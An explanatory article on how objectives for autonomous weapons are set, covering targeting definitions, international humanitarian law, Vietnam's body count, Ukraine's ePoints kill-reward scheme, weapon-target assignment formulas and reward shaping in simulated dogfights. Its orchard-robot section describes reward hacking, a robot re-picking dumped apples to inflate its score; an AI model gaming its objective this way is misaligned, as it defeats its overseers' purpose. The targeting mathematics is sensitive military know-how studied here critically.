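# Choosing objectives for autonomous targeting that do not reward killing

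## What an objective is in an autonomous weapon

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human input, but somebody still has to tell it what to attack. Its objective is the statement of success that it pursues, which can be written rules, a formula or a score from training. A landmine's objective is simply to explode under a certain weight. A system that defends a warship against missiles has a longer objective, which describes how an incoming missile looks on radar and how fast it flies.

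The US Department of Defense defines an autonomous weapon as any weapon that can select and engage targets after activation without an operator's intervention, even if an operator can override it. Lundgren and Wood (2026) use this as their standard example in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*. A United Nations expert group agreed in 2026 on similar wording for lethal systems, adding that the engagement must result in loss of life. Both definitions are broad. Lundgren and Wood point out that the American one includes landmines, missile interceptors and anti-radiation missiles (which home in on radar transmitters), all of which have existed for decades. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence used a narrower definition, reserving "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. The broad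 definition suits a study of objectives better, because crude weapons, like sophisticated ones, have objectives that can be bad.

An autonomous weapon differs from a rifle or an ordinary guided missile in who picks the target. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that the user of an autonomous weapon does not choose, and probably will not know, which person or object will trigger the strike, or exactly when and where. A soldier with a rifle can decide at the last moment not to shoot a particular person, but the user of an autonomous weapon has made her choices beforehand and in general terms. Unless somebody is watching and can intervene, those choices affect the strike only through the weapon's objective.

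### The steps of an engagement

Armed forces divide an attack into steps, often under the name "kill chain". Five are enough here: find, identify, decide, strike, assess.

Suppose a warship's radar detects an object low over the water (find). Software compares the object's speed and course with a stored description of an anti-ship missile and gets a close match (identify). The system can fire, keep watching, refer the decision to an officer or leave the object alone (decide). It fires (strike), and the radar shows whether anything is still coming (assess). If so, the sequence starts again.

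Sensors and software do most of the finding and identifying of targets, but the objective already matters at that stage. A match score of 0.8 does not determine whether to fire. Someone has to set the threshold for firing, and the right threshold depends on how bad a wrongful strike is compared with a missed one, which better sensors cannot measure.

The objective matters again at the last step, when the system assesses whether the attack has succeeded. Suppose a radar's crew switches it off and flees at the first warning of an attack. If the objective is to destroy the radar, the system has not yet succeeded and should strike. The objective could instead be a mission effect, which is the change in the military situation that the attack is supposed to bring about. If that effect is to keep the radar off for an hour, there may be nothing left to do.

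### Rewards and limits, in an orchard

The vocabulary for objectives comes largely from machine learning and is easier to learn from a civilian example. Suppose a manufacturer builds an apple-picking robot for a grower. The grower wants a good crop of ripe fruit, this year and in later years. That is hard to measure from moment to moment, so the manufacturer counts apples in the crate. The count is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity used in place of the result someone wants.

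The manufacturer then trains the robot in a simulated orchard by reinforcement learning, a method of trial and error. After each outcome, the software receives a number called the *reward*, here one point per apple, and adjusts itself to get higher rewards. The training produces a *policy*, a rule that links each situation to an action.

On a tree with 25 ripe apples and 15 unripe ones, a policy trained on this reward picks all 40, because an unripe apple scores as much as a ripe one and an apple left on the branch scores nothing. The policy may also learn to tip out the crate and pick the same apples up again. This is *reward hacking*, which means scoring well on the stated objective in a way that defeats its purpose.

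Suppose the manufacturer now gives the robot one point for picking a ripe apple and deducts two for picking an unripe one. If the robot estimates from the camera image that an apple is ripe with probability p, picking it is worth p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, on average. Leaving it is worth zero, so the robot should pick only when p is above two thirds. The robot could also leave apples under the old reward, but it had no reason to, because picking earned one point whatever the camera showed. Leaving an apple corresponds to what a weapon's designer would call a *stand-down*, the choice not to attack.

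The robot may also break branches, and the objective can address this in two ways. A *penalty* subtracts points from the reward. If breaking a branch loses the robot five points but brings eight ripe apples within reach, at one point each, the robot gains three points overall and breaks the branch. With a penalty of ten points, it leaves that branch intact but still breaks one that brings twelve apples within reach. A *constraint* is a limit stated separately from the reward, and in principle no gain in reward can outweigh it. The task is then to find the policy that picks the most ripe apples among those that break no branches. Getting a learned policy to respect that limit in practice is a separate problem.

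### Where the objective sits

The objective in an autonomous weapon is most often a programmed target class, which the ICRC calls a "target profile". This is a generalised description, such as the shape, speed, or infrared or radar signature of a type of military vehicle. The weapon attacks whatever matches the profile within its area and period of operation. How well this works depends heavily on the class. In the ICRC's examples, a merchant ship is unlikely to match a profile built on the signature of a military submarine, but fleeing civilians may well be driving the same converted utility trucks that soldiers sometimes drive. Even a good profile leaves out the reason for the attack, so a tank that its crew abandoned last week can match as well as one that is advancing.

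When there are several weapons and several targets, a formula may determine which weapon goes to which target. Operations researchers call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Suppose a ship has two interceptors, each with an even chance of stopping a missile, and faces two incoming missiles. The designers have given the first missile a value of 10, because of what it threatens, and the second a value of 4. Sending both interceptors at the first missile stops it three times in four, for an expected score of 7.5. Sending one at each gives 5 + 2 = 7, so the formula assigns both interceptors to the first missile and none to the second. If the first missile's value were 6 instead, sending both at it would score 4.5 and sending one at each would score 5, so the formula would split them. The objective is in these values, which people chose. Software that only advises a commander can use the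 same kind of formula. The ICRC does not count such software as an autonomous weapon, though its ranking may still influence what the commander attacks.

An objective can also be a reward in training. The designers run a learning system through many simulated engagements, score the outcomes and keep the resulting policy. All or nearly all of this training has to happen before the weapon goes into use. The ICRC considers a weapon whose functioning changes through learning after activation likely to be indiscriminate by nature, and Lundgren and Wood think such a weapon almost certainly could not pass the testing that lawful use requires. An objective set by a reward is harder to inspect than a target list, because the finished policy is shaped by the reward but contains no readable statement of it.

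This differs from training a target recogniser, the image software in many newer drones, though the two are easily confused. Developers train a recogniser on labelled pictures and score it on whether it labels them correctly. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes such models as learning what a category of target looks like without ever seeing the actual target. The training does not reward attacks, although the recogniser can still be badly wrong.

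The last place an objective can be is outside the machine, in the measure superiors use to judge the unit that operates it. People choose the area, the hours and the target class, and often how closely an object must match that class. If their standing or supplies depend on how many vehicles they destroy, they have a reason to make all of these choices more permissive, and cautious software will not fully protect against that. A *kill count* is any objective that scores people killed or targets destroyed, weighted or not, whether it is in the software or in the way the unit is judged.

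### The legal rules

Three rules of international humanitarian law, the law that governs the conduct of war, apply to every attack. Their main text is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The ICRC holds that they also bind states as customary law. In the treaty, a "military objective" is an object that a party may lawfully attack, not a system's objective in the sense used above.

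Under the principle of *distinction*, Article 48 obliges the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants, and civilian objects from military objectives. Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians, except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and Article 52 forbids attacks on civilian objects. Article 41 protects anyone *hors de combat*, meaning out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or sickness. In case of doubt, the parties must presume that a person is a civilian (Article 50) and that a house, a school or a place of worship is not in military use (Article 52).

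The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive relative to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Article 57(2)(a)(iii) requires planners not to launch such an attack. The test depends on what a commander could expect at the time, so a low death toll does not make a reckless attack lawful.

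Under the precautions in Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target and to choose means and methods that minimize civilian harm. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is unlawful or that the harm would be excessive, and they must warn civilians unless circumstances rule it out. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

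Engineers use a related term, *discrimination*, for a system's measured ability to tell lawful targets from protected people and objects. A high test score helps a commander comply with distinction but does not amount to compliance, because a target's legal status can change while its appearance stays the same.

With an autonomous weapon, the user has to make the legal judgements about an attack earlier. In the ICRC's view, each attack begins when a human activates the weapon, so the user must be satisfied at that point that every strike it might make, anywhere in its area and at any time while it is active, would be lawful. The ICRC also argues that judgements about a person's status cannot be reduced to numbers in a target profile, though this is open to dispute. Whether or not the ICRC is right about that, a kill count is a flawed objective because it does not measure civilian harm, the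 advantage gained or whether a less harmful method would achieve the same result.

### Autonomous attack by December 2026

According to the ICRC, armed forces typically use autonomous weapons only against missiles and other projectiles, radars and warships, and mostly where civilians are absent or barriers keep them out. Many of these weapons stay in one place, and a human operator supervises almost all of them in real time and can intervene. Mines are the main exception, and the harm they did to civilians led most states to ban anti-personnel mines in 1997.

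Limits on what autonomous weapons target are loosening. The ICRC lists swarms, AI in targeting and a widening range of targets among current military interests, and singles out loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. In Al-Monitor's *'A moral red line'?* (2026), Jean-Marc Rickli of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy says AI-equipped drones can select and engage a target that nobody determined in advance.

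The clearest report of such a weapon killing people on purpose concerns a test near Bakhmut, in eastern Ukraine. New Scientist's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026), published on 10 June, places the test two years earlier. According to Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026), ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, no human took part in choosing the targets, and two Russian soldiers died. Castellanos-Jankiewicz says "at least two" died. The source is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, who said of the chosen area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." He has an interest in the matter because he wants Ukraine to relax its rules, which prohibit fully autonomous targeting at the final stage. Small Wars Journal calls this the most concrete confirmation so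 far, but adds "if true". The test was a one-off, and Kokhanovskyy's next project, a battery of 64 interceptor drones, keeps a human for the last step.

The Bakhmut instruction is about as loose as a programmed objective can be. It named a place but no class of target, so a wounded man in that field would have met the description as well as an armed one. A narrower rule does not guarantee a better result. In July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia after its operators had, in Castellanos-Jankiewicz's words, "selected a target category, not a victim." *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found the drone's object-recognition code still readable in the wreckage.

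In both cases people set the target beforehand, as an area or a category. Most fielded systems also work from programmed target classes, and their makers did not train them on a reward for killing.

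## Kill counts as a measure of success in Vietnam and Ukraine

Armed forces scored soldiers on kills long before anyone could score software that way. The United States used the "body count" in Vietnam, and Ukraine has used a points scheme for its drone units since 2024. In both wars, soldiers changed their behaviour to raise their scores, and some have described how.

### The body count in Vietnam

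The United States wanted to keep the government of South Vietnam in power, not to conquer the North. In theory that government already held the contested territory, so nobody could measure progress by the movement of a front line. General William Westmoreland, the American commander, relied on attrition. If his troops killed soldiers of the Viet Cong (the communist guerrillas in the South) and the North Vietnamese army faster than new ones arrived, the enemy would eventually run short of men. American units went on "search and destroy" missions to find and kill as many of the enemy as they could, without trying to hold the ground afterwards. The army judged each mission by the number of enemy dead.

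Even under a theory of attrition, judging progress requires knowing both the enemy's losses and its recruitment. An army that loses 5,000 soldiers a month and recruits 6,000 is still growing. The body count was a poor measure of losses and did not include recruitment.

Officers had strong reasons to report high figures. Chuck Hagel, who was a sergeant in Vietnam and later became Secretary of Defense, said commanders used the count as "the metric and measurement of how successful you were." In a 1970 study of military professionalism, junior officers described quotas and orders to go back out and recount until they had enough bodies. The historian Christian Appy claims that commanders exaggerated their counts by 100 percent. One company commander alleged that after the Battle of Dak To, where he lost 78 men and found 10 enemy bodies, Westmoreland changed the 10 to 475.

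Body counts were inflated partly by counting dead civilians as enemies. In areas they had declared "free-fire zones", US forces reported everyone they killed as an enemy. Philip Caputo, a marine officer who became a journalist, remembered the rule of thumb as "If it's dead and Vietnamese, it's VC." In Operation Speedy Express, US forces officially counted more than 10,000 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons, more than 13 bodies for each weapon. An Army inspector general estimated the operation's civilian casualties at 5,000 to 7,000. The first reports of the My Lai massacre listed women and children as enemy combatants.

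The scoring explains much of why units in Vietnam recorded dead civilians as guerrillas. Recording a dead farmer as a guerrilla added one to a unit's total, while recording him as a farmer added nothing and might lead to an inquiry. The unit that killed him also decided how to classify him, and its members were often the only witnesses.

Senior officers agreed with the junior ones. In a 1977 survey of 173 generals who had served in Vietnam, 61 percent of those who replied said the count was often inflated. One called it "a fake – totally worthless", and another blamed the intense interest that Westmoreland and Defense Secretary Robert McNamara took in it.

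The size of the error in the final total is less clear. The Department of Defense counted 950,765 communist dead between 1965 and 1974, but its officials thought the figure was about 30 percent too high. Vietnam's government later reported 849,018 military dead for 1955 to 1975, a third of them from causes other than combat, and hundreds of thousands of soldiers are still missing. By any of these figures the losses were enormous, yet the North won the war in 1975, and an accurate count would not have changed that outcome.

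The more general mistake is known as the "McNamara fallacy", which Daniel Yankelovich, an American public-opinion researcher, described in a 1971 speech as having four steps. First, people measure what is easy to measure, which is fine as far as it goes. Second, they ignore what is hard to measure, or give it an arbitrary number. Third, they presume that it is unimportant. Finally, they deny that it exists. A story from 1962 shows how quickly this can happen. Edward Lansdale, an air force general, told McNamara that his list of metrics for the war lacked an "x-factor". McNamara pencilled it in and asked what it was. Lansdale said it was the feelings of ordinary rural Vietnamese, and McNamara reportedly erased it.

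Honest reporting could have fixed the inflated body counts in Vietnam, but even accurate counts would have been a poor proxy for the survival of the South Vietnamese government. Ukraine's scheme makes inflating the count much harder, so the more interesting problem is what to count.

### How Ukraine's points scheme works

The scheme is officially called the Army of Drones Bonus but is better known as ePoints. Ronald Alcala, a US Army colonel who teaches law at West Point, writes in the Lieber Institute's *Gamifying War* (2026) that it was introduced in August 2024. By April 2026 about 95 percent of Ukraine's drone units had joined, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine expands 'ePoints' system that rewards battlefield kills with weapons credits* (2026).

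Suppose a Ukrainian drone crew hits a Russian tank. The drone's camera has recorded the approach, and a second drone may film the result from above. The unit uploads its footage to DELTA, the software Ukrainian forces use to combine drone video, satellite images and reports from the front into one picture of the battlefield. Analysts working with Brave1, a government agency for defence technology, then watch the footage in Kyiv. Each claim needs at least two supporting videos, as The Washington Post's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* explains. If the analysts accept the claim, they mark the tank as either "hit" or "destroyed", and the two categories earn different numbers of points, according to the BBC's *Kill Russian soldiers, win points*.

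The points go to the unit, which spends them on Brave1 Market, a government website with more than 1,600 products, from drones to ground robots that carry wounded soldiers. The defence ministry pays the manufacturer. Delivery takes about ten days on average, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine just doubled rewards for eliminating Russian drone operators* (2026). Before the market opened, units exchanged their points for cash and bought equipment themselves.

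According to Alcala, a basic attack drone costs 1.3 points on the market, and a Vampire, a larger and more sophisticated model, costs 43. Killing an infantryman earns 12 points, enough for nine basic drones, and four such kills earn enough for a Vampire. Units can therefore use the points they earn to buy drones that help them earn more. One unit spent about 25,000 points that it had earned in May 2025 on 600 Vampires.

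### What each target has been worth

Ukraine treats the full list of values as classified, so the public figures come from officials and reporters. The values also change often. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) gives dates for several of the changes.

| Date | Target and result | Points | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before mid-2025 | Infantryman killed | 2 | BBC |
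| About mid-2025 | Infantryman killed | 6 | BBC |
| About mid-2025 | Tank destroyed / damaged | 40 / 20 | BBC |
| About mid-2025 | Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 50 | BBC |
| About mid-2025 | Soldier captured | ten times a kill | BBC |
| September 2025 | Infantryman | double the earlier value | Laichter |
| Published January 2026 | Infantryman killed / wounded | 12 / 8 | Lieber Institute |
| Published January 2026 | Drone operator killed / wounded | 25 / 15 | Lieber Institute |
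| Published January 2026 | Tank destroyed / damaged | 40 / 20 | Lieber Institute |
| Published January 2026 | Rocket launcher destroyed | up to 70 | Lieber Institute |
| Published January 2026 | Soldier captured with a drone's help | 120 | Lieber Institute |
| April 2026 | Drone operator killed | twice an infantryman | Laichter |
| 4 December 2026 | Jet-powered Geran-4 or Geran-5 drone hit by short-range air defence | five times an ordinary Shahed-type drone | Laichter |

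The figures are mostly consistent. Doubling 6 gives 12, and ten times 12 gives the 120 for a prisoner. The April announcement is odd because the list published in January already valued a drone operator at slightly more than two infantrymen. The ministry may have been confirming an existing value, or the January list may have been wrong for that date. The public figures don't include the value of an ordinary Shahed, the propeller-driven attack drone that Russia launches in large numbers, so the size of the fivefold reward can't be calculated from them.

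The value assigned to a person relative to a machine changed most. A tank was worth nearly seven infantrymen in mid-2025 and just over three by January 2026. Officials raised the value of an infantryman as Russia pulled its vehicles back from the front and attacked with small groups of men on foot.

For 2025, *Ukraine’s Defense Ministry rewards bonuses to drone units based on battlefield results* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) reports 820,000 targets hit and 240,000 "confirmed kills", along with 62,000 strikes on light equipment, 29,000 on heavy armour and 32,000 enemy drones destroyed. For 2026 up to 19 November, *Ukraine kept its battlefield receipts for allied cashback* (Averre, 2026) gives the Defense Ministry's figures as more than two million hits and more than 320,000 Russian soldiers killed or seriously injured. Monthly hits rose from about 105,800 in January to 257,264 in October.

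The two years are hard to compare because the 2025 "kills" may include wounded men. Emil Kastehelmi of the Black Bird Group, a Finnish organisation that analyses the war, told The Washington Post that Ukraine's casualty reports do not separate the wounded from the dead, and that some of the wounded may return to the front. Taken at face value, the figures show about 29 casualties per hundred hits in 2025 and about 16 in 2026. One likely reason for the fall is that the ministry kept adding new kinds of target to the list. Even with the higher reward for infantrymen, the scheme did not produce mainly casualties.

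### What raising a price can do

The main argument for ePoints is that commanders can redirect thousands of drone crews without giving each one an order. If Kyiv needs more of a certain target destroyed, it raises the points awarded for it. Mykhailo Fedorov, who designed the scheme and became defence minister, told the BBC, "When we change the point values, we can see how motivation changes." A user of the scheme quoted in Low (2026) says soldiers now pursue the targets the general staff wants rather than whatever is close at hand. Commanders set the priorities, but units choose the equipment because they know their own crews and terrain.

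Some evidence suggests that crews respond to the points. Kills doubled within a month of an early increase in the points for infantry, according to *Points For Kills* (Low, 2025), a summary of reporting by Politico. Fedorov said in April 2026 that the later increase had also "paid off". It is hard to say how much of either rise in kills the points caused. Russia was sending more men forward on foot, which gave crews more men to hit, and units are more likely to film and report a kill that earns more points. Nobody kept a group of units on the old point values for comparison.

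Ukraine's demand for proof is an improvement on Vietnam, where an American company could report bodies that nobody else had seen. A Ukrainian unit has to satisfy analysts who were not there and who gain nothing from its score. Chad Bird and Michelle Lukomski, two US Army lawyers, argue in the Lieber Institute's *Ready Soldier One* (2025) that the video requirement encourages obedience to the law of war, because each upload creates a record that investigators could later use against the crew. But they point out that reporters had not established whether units must submit all their footage. If units can choose, a crew that doubts the legality of a strike can withhold the video, and the deterrent mostly disappears.

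The strongest evidence that ePoints differs from a plain kill count is the reward for prisoners, whom Ukraine can exchange for its own captured soldiers. A crew earns more points on average by attempting a capture than by killing whenever the chance of a successful capture is above one in ten, even if a failed attempt lets the soldier escape. *How the Gamification of the Battlefield Is Reshaping War* (Beehner and Poltorakov, 2026) describes Russian troops surrendering in June 2025 at a position that Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade took with drones and ground robots, with no Ukrainian infantry present. However, the ministry's headline totals leave out prisoners, so it is difficult to tell how often the bonus changes what a crew does.

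Ukrainian units can now also earn points for work that kills nobody, such as reconnaissance, delivering supplies and evacuating the wounded. Evacuation by ground robot earns more than a strike on an infantry position, as Al-Majdalani (2026) notes in *Gamified War in Ukraine*. Since March 2026, a multiplier has rewarded new ways of using unmanned systems. Still, *Updated e-Points system*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, summarises the scheme as "the more targets they destroy, the more points they earn." The scheme is therefore still a kill count, though it is weighted and has useful exceptions.

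### What the points leave out

Public descriptions of ePoints include no deduction for harming civilians or for attacking someone who is surrendering, but the full list is secret, so there could be one. Bird and Lukomski write only that the system "presumably" awards points for lawful strikes alone. If they are right, an unlawful strike earns a crew zero points, the same as holding fire.

Whether a unit loses points for killing a civilian or merely earns none matters a great deal when a crew is unsure what it is looking at. Suppose it sees a man on foot and puts the chance that he is a soldier at p. A strike that kills him earns 12 points if he is a soldier and nothing if he is a civilian, and it uses up a drone worth 1.3 points. Ignoring misses, the strike gains points on average if 12p is more than 1.3, or p is above about 11 percent. If the unit lost 50 points for killing a civilian, the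 threshold would be about 83 percent. The points themselves therefore do little to discourage a crew from shooting when it is unsure, though crews also have orders, the law and their consciences to go by, and the calculation does not show that they shoot at 11 percent.

The scheme rewards a successful strike with nine times as many drones as the strike used. This makes Bird and Lukomski's prediction that the shortage of munitions will discourage hasty strikes less convincing.

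A case from April 2026 shows the difficulty with surrender. A drone from the Spartan Brigade, part of Ukraine's National Guard, flew at a Russian soldier in a field. He saw it only when it had almost reached him, threw his hands above his head and began to run. The video ends there. A second video, from a surveillance drone, shows him lying motionless. The brigade submitted both videos for points. The Washington Post, which could not independently verify them, took the man for an infantryman, worth 12 points. Additional Protocol I protects a person who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, as long as he does not try to escape. The soldier raised his hands but also ran, so it is unclear whether he was protected, and a crew has very little time to decide. If this crew had turned the drone away, it would have earned no points unless someone took him prisoner, which is hard to do with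 a drone built to explode on impact.

Lawyers disagree about whether an army may reward kills. The British manual on the law of armed conflict prohibits rewards for killing or wounding "all enemies, or of a class of enemy persons", but allows rewards for capturing them unharmed. On its face, this prohibition covers an offer of 12 points for killing any infantryman. Other countries' manuals, including the Canadian and German ones, have no such rule. Alcala quotes the British text in an article for the Lieber Institute but concludes that ePoints is lawful because it rewards only what soldiers may already do. He warns, though, that the promise of a reward could affect how they see an ambiguous situation. Russia's reported bonuses raise this problem less directly because they are for destroying equipment, such as $2,400 for a helicopter. Beehner and Poltorakov nevertheless think that the financial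 incentives in Rubicon, Russia's drone-warfare organisation, have weakened military discipline.

Sir Rich Knighton, the head of the British armed forces, described a visit to see the Ukrainian scheme in an August 2026 article for Heywood Quarterly, reported in *UK defence chief goes close to Ukraine 'kill zone'* (Parker, 2026). At a headquarters he visited, a large screen showed the total number of Russians killed that day, week and month. The total rose by eight in the two hours he was there. He compared the site where operators spend their points to any other online store, and wrote that turning killing into a game made him uncomfortable. Knighton offered the scheme as an example of how technology is changing war, and did not argue that it fails. His objection is moral, and would apply even if every points value were right.

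Soldiers have more practical complaints. Dymytro, a soldier, told the BBC that units spend too much time trying to claim each other's hits, and that some attack vehicles that are already disabled to earn more points. The second practice is a small case of reward hacking. These strikes achieve almost nothing, but fraud checks may not catch them because the footage is genuine and the drone did hit a Russian vehicle. Other soldiers the BBC spoke to were positive about the points, mainly because they can use them to replace equipment, which they use up very quickly.

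Al-Majdalani broadens this complaint with Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Units may chase targets that earn many points but matter little, or send several drones after one that another team is already attacking. They may neglect repairs, or holding an exposed position, which yields no video. This is mostly an argument about what could happen, and Dymytro's account is the closest to direct evidence for it. Ukraine has responded by awarding points for more kinds of work. That helps, but somebody then has to decide how many points a resupply run should earn compared with killing an infantryman, and Yankelovich's warning about arbitrary numbers applies to that decision.

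The hardest question, which Vietnam also raised, is whether enemy casualties are the right thing to maximise. In January 2026 President Volodymyr Zelensky called about 50,000 Russian losses a month the "optimal level", because that would exceed the reinforcements Russia can send. This is Westmoreland's theory, except that Ukraine's leaders also track the enemy's reinforcements. Fedorov said in the spring that for five months in a row Russia had lost more troops than it could mobilise. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace agrees that the losses have forced Moscow to replace men instead of expanding its army. Franz-Stefan Gady, an analyst with the Center for a New American Security, thinks it reasonable to assume that losses exceed recruitment, but says that Russia "is not going to run out of manpower" and that its forces are not shrinking much.

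Ukraine can also measure success more easily than the United States could in Vietnam, because it has a front line and can see whether it moves. Kofman told The Washington Post that killing Russian infantry will not be enough to win, and that expanding strikes deeper behind the front matters more. If he is right, the 2025 increase in the reward for killing infantrymen needed correcting in 2026, and the higher reward for killing drone operators looks like a step in that direction.

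### From battlefield footage to training data

Developers also use the videos to train software that recognises targets. The team behind DELTA runs Avengers Labs, an AI training platform with an archive of about five million annotated battlefield images of tanks, artillery, infantry, air defences and drones. Most of the images came from DELTA. Averre reports that the Avengers detection system already analyses more than 100,000 video streams a month.

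Developers still score this software on its labels rather than on kills, but the points can influence it by changing which images are collected. Crews go where they can earn points and have a reason to upload what they film there, so raising the points for infantrymen should bring in more images of infantrymen. DELTA also collects surveillance video that earned no points, which dilutes the effect. The share of the archive that comes from scored strikes is not public.

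A recogniser trained on a lopsided archive can be misled even if every label is correct. Suppose the archive holds 900 images of soldiers on foot and 100 of civilians on foot. The software may learn that nine out of ten people on foot are soldiers, along with what a uniform looks like. Suppose it is then used on a road where half the people are civilians, and the camera picks up a blurred figure equally typical of either group. The probability that the figure is a soldier is 50 percent, but software that has learned the archive's proportions will give 90 percent. Developers can correct for this if they know the true mix, but it differs from one road to the next and changes when a town empties.

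A more serious gap is the lack of footage of people whom crews chose not to attack. If a pilot follows a man for a minute, sees that he is carrying firewood and flies on, the footage is the kind of example a recogniser needs, but the pilot has no claim to submit. The same is true when someone surrenders to a drone in an unusual way, unless a capture follows. If the annotators also rely on the Kyiv analysts' verdicts, any civilian whom an analyst mistook for a soldier will enter the archive as a soldier.

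The fivefold reward of December 2026 for destroying jet-powered attack drones should do less harm to the data, since these drones have no crew on board and look nothing like a civilian on foot. The reward also affects what units buy. RBC-Ukraine's *Військові отримуватимуть єБали за знищення реактивних "Шахедів"* reports that the ministry wants the extra points to encourage the use of fast interceptor drones and autonomous turrets.

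Other countries are now training on the same images. Britain made an agreement with Ukraine in August 2026 for access to Avengers Labs, and 12 of the 92 British defence companies that applied have received it. Denmark signed its own agreement in November. If a British company trains a recogniser this winter, the value Kyiv placed on killing an infantryman the year before may therefore affect how it identifies soldiers.

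## Kill counts as the objective of software

Unlike a drone crew, software that maximises a kill count is guided only by what its designers put into the objective. In published work, military researchers have scored destruction both in formulas that assign weapons to targets and in rewards that train simulated fighter pilots.

### The weapon-target assignment formula

Alan Manne introduced the weapon-target assignment problem, the choice of which weapon to send at which target, to operations research in 1958, according to *Real-Time Heuristics and Metaheuristics for Static and Dynamic Weapon Target Assignments*. Researchers are still publishing faster ways to solve it. Pytlak, Kisiel and colleagues (2026), in *On Solving Large Scale Dynamic Weapon Target Assignment Problems*, a paper dated 1 December, start from the standard formula:

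minimise Σⱼ Vⱼ × Πᵢ (1 − pᵢⱼ)^xᵢⱼ

The letter i numbers the weapons and j numbers the targets. Vⱼ is the value somebody has given to target j, and pᵢⱼ is the probability that weapon i destroys target j. The exponent xᵢⱼ is 1 if weapon i goes to target j and 0 if it doesn't. Anything to the power of 0 is 1, so weapons sent elsewhere drop out of the calculation. Π multiplies the remaining brackets together, which gives the probability that the target survives everything fired at it. Multiplying by Vⱼ gives the enemy value expected to survive, and Σ adds this up over all targets. The best assignment is the one with the lowest total.

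Suppose an army has two weapons, A and B, and two targets, a rocket launcher valued at 10 and an ammunition truck valued at 6. Weapon A destroys the launcher with probability 0.8 and the truck with probability 0.6. Weapon B's probability is 0.5 for either target.

| Assignment | Launcher survives | Truck survives | Expected surviving value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A at launcher, B at truck | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 + 3 = 5 |
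| B at launcher, A at truck | 0.5 | 0.4 | 5 + 2.4 = 7.4 |
| Both at launcher | 0.1 | 1 | 1 + 6 = 7 |
| Both at truck | 1 | 0.2 | 10 + 1.2 = 11.2 |

The formula assigns weapon A to the launcher and weapon B to the truck. As with the ship's interceptors, a different value can change the assignment. If the launcher were worth 40, the formula would assign both weapons to it.

If the launcher stood beside a block of flats, an attack on it might kill two civilians on average. The table would stay the same, because neither the values nor the probabilities of destruction depend on who lives nearby, so someone has to add the civilians to the formula. If the army adds a penalty of w for each expected civilian death, the split assignment scores 5 + 2w, while sending both weapons at the truck still scores 11.2. The formula then selects the second assignment, which spares the launcher, only if w is above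 3.1, or about half the value of the truck.

The standard formula also makes a stand-down unlikely. Pytlak and colleagues require every launcher to fire at exactly one target, which rules out holding a weapon back. Two other papers from November 2026 do allow it: *Probabilistic Weapon-Target Allocation Models for the Critical Infrastructure Protection* (Norkin, 2026) and *Distributed Marginal Return* (Mammadov, Pearce and colleagues, 2026). But if weapons have no cost in the formula, firing one more can never worsen the score. Mammadov and colleagues therefore add the cost of the weapons to the surviving value. If each weapon in the example costs 4, the best score comes from keeping B in reserve, but only because firing it at the truck would cost more than the 3 points of enemy value it removes.

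Researchers have added many other terms to the formula. Norkin, who reverses it to maximise expected damage, includes a minimum probability of destruction for targets that an army must hit with near certainty. Earlier work that Mammadov and colleagues review has terms for the defender's own assets and for weapons that arrive at the wrong time. They write in their introduction that advanced assignment algorithms "minimize collateral damage", but the formula they solve contains only surviving target value and weapon costs. Using fewer weapons may well harm fewer bystanders, but nothing in the formula prevents the algorithm from choosing a more harmful assignment that scores better.

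*Effect-based weapon-target assignment with minimised collateral damage* (Bogdanowicz, Tolano and Patel, 2016) shows that the omission is a choice. Its algorithm meets a desired level of damage for each target with as little excess destruction and collateral damage as possible.

The omission matters less in air defence, the setting for much of this work. The targets of Pytlak and colleagues are aircraft and missiles threatening a protected site, and an earlier stage of the software estimates how likely each one is to strike it. Destroying an incoming missile is very close to what the defender wants, although falling debris can still do harm. The same formula fits vehicles in a town much less well, but nothing in the mathematics prevents its use there. Recent methods can also handle more than 10,000 weapons and targets. At that scale, people will probably set values by category without checking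 whether each target's value makes sense.

### Rewards in simulated air combat

The AlphaDogfight Trials of 2020 are the best-known case of training software to fight. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds US military research, pitted programs from eight finalists against each other in close-range fights between simulated F-16s. Lockheed Martin's program came second and beat a graduate of the US Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course in all five of their fights.

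*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) explains how the team trained its agent. The simulator gave a reward only for damage to the opponent, which an agent inflicted by keeping its nose pointed at the other aircraft from within a certain range. An untrained agent almost never manages this, so it has almost no rewards to learn from. The team therefore used reward shaping, which adds smaller rewards for intermediate steps. Their agent gained points for getting behind its opponent and closing in. It lost points for being in the opponent's sights, flying too low, or coming so close that it might overshoot.

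The details of the reward strongly influenced how the agent flew. The team trained three separate policies and a fourth that switched between them. One of the three earned reward for its position relative to the opponent and learned to settle in behind the opponent's tail. The other two instead earned reward for pointing at the opponent, and they attacked from every side, including head-on. One of these two also earned more for shots at close range, and took them even though they could expose it to a counter-attack.

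None of these rewards concerns whether to attack. The contest had only one other aircraft, which was always hostile, and the simulator reported its position exactly, so an agent trained this way has never encountered an airliner or a doubtful identification. That is fine for a competition, but DARPA chose the dogfight as a first step towards harder missions, such as suppressing air defences, where choosing the wrong target is a real possibility.

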